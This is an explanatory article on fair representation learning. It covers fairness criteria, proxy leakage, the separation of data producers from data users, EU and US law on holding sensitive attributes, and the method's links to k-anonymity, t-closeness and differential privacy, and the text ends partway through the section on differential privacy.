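# Fair representation learning: cleaning data so that any classifier trained on it inherits group fairness

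## Group fairness and the three points at which it can be enforced

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that alters data about people before anyone trains a model on it. Its methods transform each person's record so that it no longer reveals whether they belong to a particular group, such as a sex, race or age band, but still supports useful predictions. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the approach when statistical models were beginning to influence loans, insurance rates, policing and university admissions.

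Such models can treat groups unequally even if nobody intends it. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) gives several causes. One is that the training data may not record what the model is meant to predict. A model meant to predict who will commit a crime learns from data on whom the police arrested, and the police arrest more people where they patrol more. Another is that a learning algorithm that minimises average error will fit the larger group if it cannot fit both groups well. This can happen when students from a large group sit an admissions test several times and report only their best score, while students from a small group sit it once, because the same score then means different things in the two groups.

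### A lender and its records

A lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. It has records of past borrowers, each with three parts. The features X are what the lender knew when the borrower applied: income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode. The sensitive attribute S is the characteristic that the decision should not depend on, here membership of group A (S = 0) or group B (S = 1). The label Y is the outcome, 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if they defaulted. A learning algorithm uses the records to find a classifier, a rule that turns X into a decision Ŷ ("Y-hat"), with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

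Fair representation learning adds one more quantity, the representation Z. An encoder, which is a function that may include some randomness, turns X into Z, and the lender trains its classifier on Z in place of X. (Letters differ between papers: some write A for the sensitive attribute, and a few write Z for it.)

Suppose the lender tries out an ordinary classifier, with no encoder, on 300 past borrowers whose outcomes it already knows.

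| Outcome and decision | Group A (S = 0) | Group B (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, classifier approves | 126 | 35 |
| Repaid, classifier refuses | 14 | 15 |
| Defaulted, classifier approves | 24 | 10 |
| Defaulted, classifier refuses | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

Group fairness means that some rate computed from a table like this one is equal in both groups. The groups here differ in their base rate, the share of people whose true label is positive. In group A, 140 of 200 people repaid (70%), compared with 50 of 100 in group B (50%).

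Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, is the requirement that both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

The vertical bar reads "given". The demographic parity gap is the distance from this ideal:

gap = | Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) |

The classifier approves 150 of 200 people in group A (0.75) and 45 of 100 in group B (0.45), so the gap is 0.30. Some researchers instead divide the lower rate by the higher, which gives 0.60, below the 0.8 that the "80% rule" in the legal literature would require.

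Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different criterion, equalized odds, which compares only people with the same true outcome:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

For y = 1, equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate, the share of good borrowers who get a loan. The rates are 126/140 = 0.90 in group A and 35/50 = 0.70 in group B. For y = 0, it requires the same false positive rate, the share of defaulters who get a loan. The rates are 24/60 = 0.40 in group A and 10/50 = 0.20 in group B. The classifier violates equalized odds, with a gap of 0.20 between the groups in both rates. A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition for y = 1.

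### What the two criteria permit

Hardt and colleagues designed equalized odds because they found two flaws in demographic parity. First, parity permits careless selection within a group. The lender could approve 100 people in group A, all good borrowers, and choose 50 people in group B by lottery, about 25 of whom would default. Both approval rates would be 50%, so the gap would be zero. Second, parity rules out the perfect classifier. A lender that could foresee every outcome would approve 70% of group A and 50% of group B, which satisfies equalized odds exactly but leaves a parity gap of 0.20.

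The conflict between the criteria follows from simple algebra. If a classifier has the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f in both groups, its demographic parity gap equals |t − f| multiplied by the difference in base rates. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the lender approves 124 of 200 people in group A and 50 of 100 in group B, so the gap is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if t = f, in which case the classifier approves good and bad borrowers equally often and is useless. In the same example, 90% of approved borrowers in group A repay, but only 80% of those in group B do. Chouldechova and Roth report that, outside trivial cases, no classifier can equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and the share of positive predictions that are correct across groups.

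A dispute over admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, shows how hard the choice can be. Kilbertus (2021) explains in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. After adjustment for department, women did slightly better than men, but the overall rates still violated demographic parity. Kilbertus also warns against concluding from the adjusted rates that admissions were fair, since a department's hostility to women or a lack of role models may have influenced where women applied.

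Equalized odds also has a weakness, because it relies on the recorded outcome Y. If Y is wrong more often for one group than for the other, a classifier's error rates can be equal when measured against Y but unequal when measured against the true outcome. Demographic parity does not use Y, so it avoids this problem, but it ignores real differences in outcome. Most fair representation methods are designed to satisfy demographic parity, and some equalized odds. Both criteria concern group averages, so neither protects a particular person, and a well-qualified applicant in group B may still be rejected in favor of a less qualified one.

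### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

Fairness through unawareness, or through blindness, means deleting the column S and training on everything else. It fails because other features carry the same information. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls these redundant encodings. The paper's example of discrimination that relies on them is redlining, the well-known practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or are people of colour.

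Suppose the lender's postcodes divide its 300 borrowers into two districts, North and South. North has 180 people from group A and 20 from group B, and South has 20 from group A and 80 from group B. In both districts, 70% of group A and 50% of group B repay, so where people live has no bearing on repayment within a group. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 60%.

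When the data includes S and no other useful feature, the lender approves all of group A and none of group B, a gap of 1.0. Suppose it then deletes S. In North, 136 of 200 people repaid (68%), and in South, 54 of 100 did (54%). The lender approves North and refuses South, so it approves 90% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap falls only to 0.70, even though the classifier has no access to anyone's group. Postcode is useful to the classifier only as a substitute for S. Guessing group A for everyone in North and group B for everyone in South is correct for 90% of group A and 80% of group B. The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, is 0.85, where chance would give 0.5.

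A classifier can also infer a person's group from several weak proxies. Nine features whose errors are independent, each of which matches the group only 70% of the time, identify it about 90% of the time by majority vote. Dwork and colleagues point to a study that predicted men's sexual orientation from that of their male friends on Facebook, and stress that such encodings can do harm even if nobody knows they exist. Benchmark datasets contain proxies too. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021), a paper on how to audit models when S is missing, keeps marital status in a Taiwanese credit-card dataset but drops it from a census dataset, where it trivially predicts the sensitive attribute.

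The lender could delete the proxies as well, but it would soon have too little data left to predict repayment, because the income and years in a job it needs for this also differ between groups. Without S, the lender also cannot compute the demographic parity gap, so it will not notice that one exists.

### Before, during and after training

The lender's process runs in a line:

records (X, S, Y) → training → classifier → decisions Ŷ

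Researchers sort methods for reducing unfairness by where on this line they intervene. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still follows this division. Pre-processing changes the records before training starts, for instance by giving some people's records more weight or by replacing X with Z. In-training methods, which many papers call in-processing, change the learning objective to include both accuracy and a fairness criterion. Post-processing adjusts the outputs of a finished model, for instance by setting a different approval threshold for each group. Some methods can fall between these categories. For example, the course text *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* places resampling of the data between pre-processing and in-training methods.

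Fair representation learning is a form of pre-processing, and the data it produces is meant to be safe to give to any learner. If Z contains no information about S, a classifier that uses only Z cannot tell the groups apart, so its approval rates are equal across groups whatever algorithm produced it. Zemel and colleagues describe the representation as a way to turn any classification algorithm into a fair one by running it on the sanitised data. The lender could use the same Z to approve loans, set credit limits and choose whom to send advertisements, and the party that cleans the data need not be the one that makes the decisions. Chouldechova and Roth qualify the claim with "in principle", because it depends on how thoroughly the encoder has removed the link to S. A user with a stronger model than the one that guided the cleaning may still recover S from Z.

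### The datasets

Researchers test these methods on a small set of public datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed more than 500 articles and found Adult in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. Heritage Health and the newer ACSIncome also appear repeatedly in work on representations.

| Dataset | People | What the classifier predicts | Usual sensitive attribute |
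|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 respondents to a 1994 US census survey | Income above $50,000 a year | Sex; also race or age |
| German Credit | 1,000 borrowers from a bank in southern Germany, 1973–75 | Good or bad credit | Age or sex |
| COMPAS | Defendants in Broward County, Florida, 2013–14 | A new arrest within two years | Race; also sex |
| Heritage Health | More than 60,000 patients with insurance claims and medical records | Illness score above zero, or any days in hospital | Age; also sex |
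| ACSIncome | About 1.66 million respondents to a 2018 US census survey | Income above $50,000 a year | Race or sex; also marital status |

Several of these datasets have faults that affect what a fairness result on them means. In German Credit, women who are married, separated or divorced share a code with single men, so nobody can reliably recover a borrower's sex, yet Fabris and colleagues found many papers that use sex as the sensitive attribute. The COMPAS data come from an audit of a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Their labels record re-arrest, which depends on where and whom the police patrol, so Y may be wrong at different rates for different groups.

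The prediction task on Heritage Health changes from paper to paper. Zemel and colleagues predicted whether a patient would spend any days in hospital and split patients at age 65. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) predicts the Charlson Index, a measure of other illnesses that estimates the risk of death, and splits patients at age 70. Accuracy figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

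Adult has received the closest scrutiny. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the dataset to its source and rebuilt it with exact incomes in place of the yes-or-no label. The main problem was the $50,000 threshold. Median income in 1994 was $26,000, and the threshold sat at the 76th percentile of the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. The large majority of women and Black people in the data therefore have the label 0, and a model can be accurate on them by predicting 0 nearly every time. A standard logistic regression reached 85% accuracy overall but 92.7% on women and 91.4% on Black people, whereas models usually do worse on disadvantaged groups.

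When Ding and colleagues varied the income threshold, achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more near $25,000 than near $50,000. A method tested only on Adult can therefore appear to lose less accuracy than it would elsewhere.

They built ACSIncome to replace Adult, using the American Community Survey, a much larger census product that covers every state. Their release includes each year from 2014 to 2018, so researchers can train a model on one state or year and test it on another. ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 threshold so that researchers can swap it in for Adult, but it also comes in versions with other thresholds. The data are entirely American, and the prediction task is still one that Fabris and colleagues consider contrived in Adult's case, since few real decisions depend on guessing whether someone earns more than $50,000.

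*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) still uses the Adult dataset in its experiments, along with Heritage Health and the Californian part of ACSIncome. The sensitive attribute is sex in Adult and Heritage Health, and marital status, in five categories, in ACSIncome.

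## Why one party cleans the data and another makes the predictions

An organisation that holds data about people often sells or lends it to others, but cannot see or control the models the recipients train on it. The argument for a separate cleaning step starts from this lack of control.

Dwork and colleagues had online advertising in mind. They drew on a Wall Street Journal report about x+1, a tracking network that collected visitors' browsing history, location and shopping habits and sorted them into 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", held people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. Capital One used the groups to choose which credit card to show a visitor. Dwork and colleagues worried about steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minority groups towards worse credit offers.

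Their proposal gives the network and the card company different jobs. The network, as data owner, is the party that everyone has to trust. Capital One is the vendor, which wants to classify people and needs no one's trust. The vendor states how costly each possible assignment of a person to a group would be for its business. The owner then computes the assignment that costs the vendor least, subject to a fairness constraint: similar people must have similar chances of landing in each group. If M(x) is the list of person x's chances, the constraint is

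D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart two such lists are, and d is a public measure of how much two people differ for the task at hand.

The vendor cannot undo the constraint, whatever it then does with the groups. Suppose two visitors' chances of being assigned to each group differ by at most 0.1 in total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. If the vendor sees only their groups, their chances of seeing the premium card also differ by at most 0.1, even if the vendor's rule is partly random. Dwork and colleagues argue that the vendor can therefore use all its market research freely and stop worrying about regulators. However, the constraint protects pairs of individuals, so demographic parity follows from it only if the two demographic groups as a whole lie close together under d.

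The scheme required someone to supply the distance measure d, and it could assign only people already in the dataset. Zemel and colleagues replaced it with a mapping learned from examples that can also be applied to new people, and they required the representation itself to satisfy parity between groups. They kept the division of labour, in which an impartial party builds the mapping, perhaps under a regulator's supervision, and the vendor may only choose how to turn representations into outcomes. They called such a representation "composable and not ad hoc", because nobody has to design a new fairness method for each classifier.

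### Producer, user and regulator

McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Representation Learning*, made the regulator a separate party. They also argued that cleaning data solves a different problem from training a fair classifier. A bank that has access to S and is trusted to use it well can balance accuracy against fairness directly, and cleaning the data first only limits its options. Cleaning becomes worthwhile when nobody trusts the bank with S.

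| Party | Example in lending | What it knows | What it does | What it can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data producer | Credit bureau | X, S and the encoder | Trains the encoder, applies it to each applicant and releases Z | How well anyone can guess S from Z, and how much Z differs from X |
| Data user | Bank | Z and its own customers' outcomes Y | Trains a classifier and makes decisions | Accuracy, but not parity, because it lacks S |
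| Data regulator | Government authority | The producer's guarantees | Oversees fair use of the data | Whether the guarantees hold, if it can test the encoder on people whose S it knows |

The producer does not need Y, the bank's record of who repaid. In *Provably Fair Representations* (2018), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, the producer trains the encoder on X and S alone, so the bank does not have to share Y, which may be commercially confidential. The same Z can then serve prediction tasks that the producer does not know about. The researchers left Y unaltered because a bank has no reason to predict doctored labels accurately.

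The producer gives the regulator guarantees about how unequally any decision based on Z could treat the two groups, and about how far cleaning might lead to different decisions about similar people. It gives the bank a guarantee about how much accuracy the bank could lose.

These guarantees matter because the bank's own results are poor evidence that the data is clean. McNamara and colleagues point out that a user who cares only about accuracy may have a perverse incentive to test the data with a weak learning algorithm. That algorithm may miss the traces of S that remain in Z, which makes the data look clean. The bank can then exploit those traces with a stronger algorithm.

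Separating the two roles can worsen the best achievable result, and McNamara and colleagues call this loss the cost of mistrust. They score a classifier by its prediction error minus a weighted fairness term, so lower is better. The cost of mistrust is the best score anyone can reach with Z minus the best score a trusted user can reach with X. It is never negative, because anyone who has X and the encoder can also compute Z. In their smallest example, there are two equally common types of people, and the encoder gives both the same Z. If the best classifier would treat both types alike anyway, the cost of mistrust is zero. If it would approve one type and refuse the other, nobody can reproduce that rule from Z, and the cost of mistrust in their example is 0.05.

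The two parties can be teams in the same company. If several teams want to use the company's data on job applicants, one team can clean it for the rest. McNamara and colleagues see this division of work as a source of checks and balances.

### Indifferent and malicious users

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* describes two types of user that a data owner should prepare for. An indifferent user wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair. A malicious user sets out to discriminate by S. (The paper's word is "adversarial", but in this field an adversary is usually a model trained to guess S from Z.)

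The lender with two districts shows why a test with an indifferent user is not enough. Suppose its data contains only postcodes, and that 68% of borrowers repaid in North and 54% in South. If an indifferent lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, it approves everybody, and its demographic parity gap is zero. A malicious lender with the same data can approve North and refuse South, which brings back the gap of 0.70.

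A producer that tested the postcodes only with the indifferent lender would conclude that they were safe. But if that lender later raised its threshold to 60%, it would create the same gap without any ill will. The producer cannot know which threshold each user will choose, or what else that user will want to predict.

A limit on the malicious user's gap solves this problem because it applies to every user. The malicious user looks for the rule with the largest possible gap, so an indifferent user with the same data cannot produce a larger one, even by accident.

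The producer has to limit what a malicious user can do while keeping Z useful to an indifferent one. Giving all applicants the same Z would defeat every malicious user, but it would also make Z useless for prediction. The paper trains its encoder with simulated versions of both users. The simulated malicious user must be strong, since a weak one would lead the producer to underestimate the harm a real one could do.

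Even a perfect guarantee covers only the sensitive attribute that the producer chose. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertising network that protects HIV status. Suppose 1,000 people are HIV-positive and 200 of them have AIDS. The network puts those 200 in one category, together with 20% of all HIV-negative people. The category now holds 20% of each group, so parity holds and the category reveals nothing about HIV status. An advertiser that rejects everyone in the category still excludes every person with AIDS, and loses only a fifth of its HIV-negative customers. To prevent this, the network would have to treat AIDS as a sensitive attribute too.

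### What a credit bureau would gain

Suppose a credit bureau supplies ten lenders, and each lender has five models that it retrains every quarter. Together the lenders produce 200 models a year. To check them all for fairness, a regulator would need access to every model, and each lender would need S to check its own. If the bureau released only Z, the regulator could inspect a single encoder, and inspect it again when the bureau changed it or the borrower population shifted.

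The lenders would also never handle S, so they could not misuse it or lose it in a data breach. The bureau would clean the data once, and a lender could start a new product without asking for a new version.

These gains depend on several conditions, and lending puts all of them under strain.

**The user must have no other access to X or S.** A bank meets its applicants and has their names, addresses and often years of their transactions. It also needs to know which Z belongs to which borrower so that it can match Z to its repayment records. If the bank adds the applicant's postcode to Z, it can again approve North and refuse South, and the gap of 0.70 returns however well the bureau cleaned its data. An advertiser that knows only what the network supplies about a visitor fits the scheme much better.

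**The encoder must process every new case.** In *Provably Fair Representations*, the producer computes Z for each new person and the user then decides, so a bank would have to obtain Z from the bureau for each application. The bureau could not give the bank the encoder instead, because the bank would need X to run it. The paper's design also makes cheating easy. Its Z has the same columns as X, which helps people interpret it but also means that a classifier trained on cleaned incomes and debts will run on the original ones. If the bank uses the original data, the guarantee no longer applies.

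**The bureau must control what users can combine.** Suppose it makes one representation for car lenders and another for mortgage lenders. For each person it tosses a coin. The car lenders' version records the result, while the mortgage lenders' version records the same result for group A and the opposite result for group B. Each version alone is a fair coin toss and reveals nothing about S, but anyone who has both can identify every person's group by checking whether the results match. Two encoders trained for different tasks could accidentally leak information in the same way, to a lesser degree. The bureau can release one representation to everybody, which will suit some lenders' tasks better than others, or it can test every combination its customers might assemble. If its encoder includes randomness, it should also compute each person's Z only once, because a lender could learn more from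 several versions of Z than from one.

**The others must be able to trust the producer.** The bureau holds S, chooses which groups to protect and decides how thoroughly to clean. It also earns its money from lenders, who pay for data that predicts well. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* notes that a data owner that cared only about its customers' predictions would give them as much data as possible. Moving responsibility for fairness from the bank to the bureau therefore leaves a conflict of interest, so the regulator has to test the encoder itself.

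None of the papers that propose this division of labour documents a data supplier that has adopted it. The network x+1 did sort people for Capital One, but Dwork and colleagues used it only to illustrate what a fair system could look like. The credit bureau in McNamara and colleagues' work is also an illustration, and their experiments use the Adult and COMPAS datasets. Nobody has shown that the conditions for this separation hold in a working credit market.

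### European law on using S to correct bias

A producer needs S to clean data, and the law restricts who may hold S. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A producer therefore needs an exception to remove traces of race, but only an ordinary legal basis for using personal data to remove traces of sex or age.

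Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created such an exception. It allowed the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them, to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems under the Act include those that assess people's creditworthiness. To use the exception, a provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit reuse of the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias.

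The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, added Article 4a to the Act. It extends the exception to deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Legislators reasoned that bias can also come from deployers and from systems that are not high-risk. Their example was a tool that scores applications for public permits. The same conditions apply, and the use of sensitive data must still be strictly necessary.

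That standard was disputed during the negotiations. The EU's data protection authorities asked for it in a joint opinion in January 2026, as the National Law Review reported, and the final agreement reinstated it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. It also postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Legislators wanted the exception to apply earlier, so that providers could lawfully work on bias before those duties begin.

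The separation of roles fits the rules for data producers in one respect. A bureau that keeps S and releases only Z complies with the ban on sharing sensitive data, as long as nobody can recover S from Z.

The duty to delete S is harder to meet. A bureau needs S to train its encoder and again to test it when the population changes, so it would have to justify each use or each extension. An encoder that requires every new applicant's S would be even harder to justify, because the bureau could never stop collecting it. The bureau must also fit one of the roles that the exception covers. If it trains and runs an encoder, it can argue that it is a provider or deployer of an AI model, but the legislators do not discuss companies whose only product is cleaned data in their explanation. Z is still personal data, because the bank has to link it to a named applicant, so the bureau needs a separate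 legal basis to release it.

### American law on treatment and impact

US civil rights law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as by barring women from being police officers. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification. Cleaning data can reduce the risk of disparate impact, but using S to do it may expose the producer's customers to disparate treatment claims.

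In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven had engaged in disparate treatment when it discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. An employer may take such a step only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Section 703(l) of Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, also forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

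The encoder of McNamara and colleagues uses S during training but only X for a new person, so two applicants with identical records receive the same Z whatever their group. The method of Zemel and colleagues can weight features differently for each group, so it needs each new person's S and may give those two applicants different representations. A lawyer could challenge either design, but the group-specific one is easier to challenge, and in a hiring test it comes close to what section 703(l) forbids. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either type of learned encoder.

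An American credit bureau would also struggle to obtain S. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. It makes exceptions, notably for monitoring mortgage lending, but for most other loans the bureau would have to find S elsewhere or estimate it.

Federal policy has turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a rulemaking to remove the disparate-impact test from Regulation B, and in December the Justice Department deleted similar provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

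In September 2026 the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states responded with *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They accused the federal government of falsely labelling civil rights protections illegal through executive orders, agency memoranda and the terms of federal grants. They wrote that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite laws that Congress has passed. State agencies and private litigants can still bring cases, and the states' own laws cover both discriminatory intent and discriminatory effect. The guidance creates no new rights or duties, but it indicates how the fourteen offices intend to interpret the law. It also lists data collection as one way for organisations to make sure their practices are fair, which supports holding S to measure gaps.

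A producer with customers across the country therefore has to consider two legal risks to them. States and individuals may sue the customers if the data leads to unequal outcomes, but the customers may also face claims of disparate treatment if the producer uses S too directly to prevent those outcomes. The federal government is also currently hostile to the main legal reason for using S at all.

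The producer may also face liability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court for northern California, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. Workday sells the software to employers and does not hire the applicants itself. In July 2024 the court allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to its software the task of rejecting or advancing candidates. It dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 it let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

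A producer that only releases Z is less involved in the decision than Workday, because it does not recommend or reject anyone. The difference is smaller if Z is close to a finished score that users apply with little thought. The case also concerns employment law, so it does not settle what would happen to a credit bureau. Buying cleaned data does not make the user immune, because Title VII has no exemption for an employer whose data came from a fair source. Giving the vendor the freedom from regulatory concerns that Dwork and colleagues promised would therefore require a change in the law.

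## What the approach took from privacy-preserving data publishing

Hospitals and government agencies publish tables of individual records for researchers to study, and must do so without exposing anyone's private information. Removing the names is not enough. An agency that buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees released medical records without names, but with each patient's sex, date of birth and postcode. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched those three facts against the state's voter register and found the governor's medical records, as Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues recount in *ℓ-Diversity*. Sweeney also estimated that these three facts single out 87% of the US population.

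A data producer that wants to hide S faces the same problem that privacy researchers study, but with different information to hide. They had worked on it for years before the first work on fair representation learning, and several of their definitions carry over almost unchanged.

### Three conditions, tried on nine patients

Suppose a clinic wants to publish the results of a virus test.

| Patient | Sex | Age | District | Virus test |
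|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | 24 | East | Positive |
| 2 (Ben) | Man | 27 | East | Positive |
| 3 | Man | 29 | West | Positive |
| 4 | Man | 33 | East | Negative |
| 5 | Woman | 35 | West | Negative |
| 6 | Man | 38 | West | Negative |
| 7 | Woman | 41 | West | Negative |
| 8 | Man | 44 | West | Negative |
| 9 | Man | 48 | West | Negative |

A neighbour knows that Ben went to the clinic, is 27 and lives in East. Only one row fits, so the neighbour learns his result even if the clinic leaves out his name. Sex, age and district are called quasi-identifiers because none names a person, but together they can single one out. The clinic can protect Ben by making these details vaguer or leaving some out. Here are three tables it could publish instead.

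| Published with the test result | Positive tests in each class | Conditions met | Ben's chance of infection, as the neighbour sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in decades | 20s: 3 of 3; 30s: 0 of 3; 40s: 0 of 3 | 3-anonymity | 100% |
| District | East: 2 of 3; West: 1 of 6 | 3-anonymity, 2-diversity | 67% |
| Sex | Women: 1 of 3; men: 2 of 6 | 3-anonymity, 2-diversity, t-closeness with t = 0 | 33% |

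Pierangela Samarati and Sweeney proposed k-anonymity, which requires every row to share its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 other rows. Rows that share them form an equivalence class. The table with ages in decades has three classes of three, so it is 3-anonymous, and the neighbour cannot tell which row is Ben's. But everyone in their twenties tested positive, so the neighbour still learns that Ben did. Machanavajjhala and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack and calculate that it would often succeed. If a 5-anonymous table covers 60,000 people and its sensitive column has three possible values, unrelated to the other columns, about 148 classes would contain only one sensitive value, exposing 740 people.

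Their remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires each class to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the secret, which in the simplest version means ℓ different values. The table by district is 2-diverse, because each district has both positive and negative results. But two thirds of the patients in East tested positive, compared with a third of all patients, so the neighbour now thinks Ben is twice as likely to be infected as the average patient.

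Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, call this a skewness attack. They point out that a class with 49 positive results and one negative and a class with one positive and 49 negatives are equally diverse, although their members face very different risks. Diversity also ignores what the values mean. If the secret is salary and a class contains people who earn 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000, the class is 3-diverse, but a reader learns that everyone in it is badly paid.

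Li and colleagues therefore proposed t-closeness, which requires the distribution of the secret in each class to lie within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. If the secret has two values, the distance is the difference between the percentage of records with one of those values in the class and the percentage in the whole table. For salaries they use the earth mover's distance, which treats a shift from 3,000 to 4,000 as smaller than a shift from 3,000 to 11,000. The table by sex has t = 0 because a third of the women and a third of the men tested positive, so the neighbour learns nothing new from Ben's sex.

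A medical researcher also learns nothing from it, because all the infected patients were in their twenties and the table by sex hides this pattern. *From t-closeness to differential privacy and vice versa in data anonymization* (2015) notes that the original proposal did not mention how much utility t-closeness is likely to destroy. The medical researcher wants to study the disease, which is the secret itself. The loss is less serious when the secret is S, because a bank wants to predict repayment and loses only the part of its prediction that depends on S.

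### The same condition with S as the secret

Suppose an employer wants to avoid hiring infected people and obtains the table by district. If it rejects everyone from East, it rejects two of the three infected patients and one of the six others, so the two rejection rates differ by 0.50. If it had the table by sex instead and rejected all women, it would reject a third of the infected patients and a third of the others, so the rates would not differ.

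The general link follows from Bayes' rule. Let Z be the class a person belongs to, p the share of the whole population with S = 1, and q the share with S = 1 among people with Z = k. Then

Pr(Z = k | S = 1) − Pr(Z = k | S = 0) = Pr(Z = k) × (q − p) / (p(1 − p))

When t = 0, q equals p in every class, so both groups have the same distribution over Z, which is the condition for a perfectly fair representation.

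For larger values of t, the two conditions are no longer equivalent. Adding up the differences over all classes shows that t-closeness limits the demographic parity gap of any classifier to t / (2p(1 − p)), where p is one group's share of the population. This limit is 2t when the groups are of equal size and 5.6t when one group is a tenth of the population, so even a small t can permit a large gap when one group is small. For example, suppose t = 0.05 and the encoder produces two equally common values of Z, one with 15% minority members and the other with 5%. A classifier that approves everyone with the first value and no one else approves 75% of the minority and 47% of the majority.

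Parity is weaker than t-closeness in another respect. Zemel and colleagues add up the differences between the groups over all values of Z and try to make the total small. They argue that a small total keeps q close to p for each value, which is true of values that many people share but can fail for rare ones. If 1% of group B and nobody in group A receives Z = 7, this adds only 0.01 to the total, yet anyone with Z = 7 is certainly in group B. The leak hardly affects approval rates, but it would be serious if membership of group B were a secret.

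Ruggieri (2014), in *Using t-closeness anonymity to control for non-discrimination*, proved a related result for α-protection, which limits how strongly the decision rules that can be mined from a dataset disadvantage a protected group. A table that satisfies t-closeness is also α-protective, with a limit that depends on t and the chosen measure of discrimination. Ruggieri could therefore adapt existing anonymisation algorithms to prevent discrimination. In *Anti-discrimination Analysis Using Privacy Attack Strategies*, also from 2014, Ruggieri used privacy attack techniques to detect discrimination. An authority can use them to look for hidden discrimination in published data because its position is much like that of an attacker trying to uncover a secret.

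Anonymity does not reduce discrimination by itself, however. Hajian's 2013 thesis, *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining*, shows this with an example of seven credit applicants. The lender refused two of three women and one of four men, so the refusal rate for women was 2.67 times the rate for men. If an anonymisation algorithm replaces a refused woman's sex with "any", the ratio falls to 2, but if it replaces the approved woman's, the ratio rises to 4. Merging categories can also spread discrimination. If a lender treats dancers badly and the algorithm merges dancers and writers into "artists", writers may be treated badly too.

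Hajian modified Incognito, an algorithm that searches for ways to coarsen a table until it is k-anonymous, so that the result also had to be α-protective. The quality of the published data was the same as with privacy protection alone, or only slightly worse. The thesis also adapts rule hiding to remove discriminatory rules. Rule hiding is a privacy technique that alters records so that nobody can mine a confidential pattern from them.

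### Differential privacy and a limit on the parity gap

All three conditions require the publisher to guess what an attacker already knows, because it has to decide which columns are quasi-identifiers. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and others introduced in 2006, needs no such guess. It applies to a randomised procedure M that takes a database and produces some output, such as a statistic or a trained model. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set E of possible outputs,

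Pr(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ E)

With ε = 0.2, e^ε is about 1.22, so adding or changing one person's record can't make any result more than about 22% more likely. Whatever an attacker already knows, the output reveals little about whether Ben's record was in the database.

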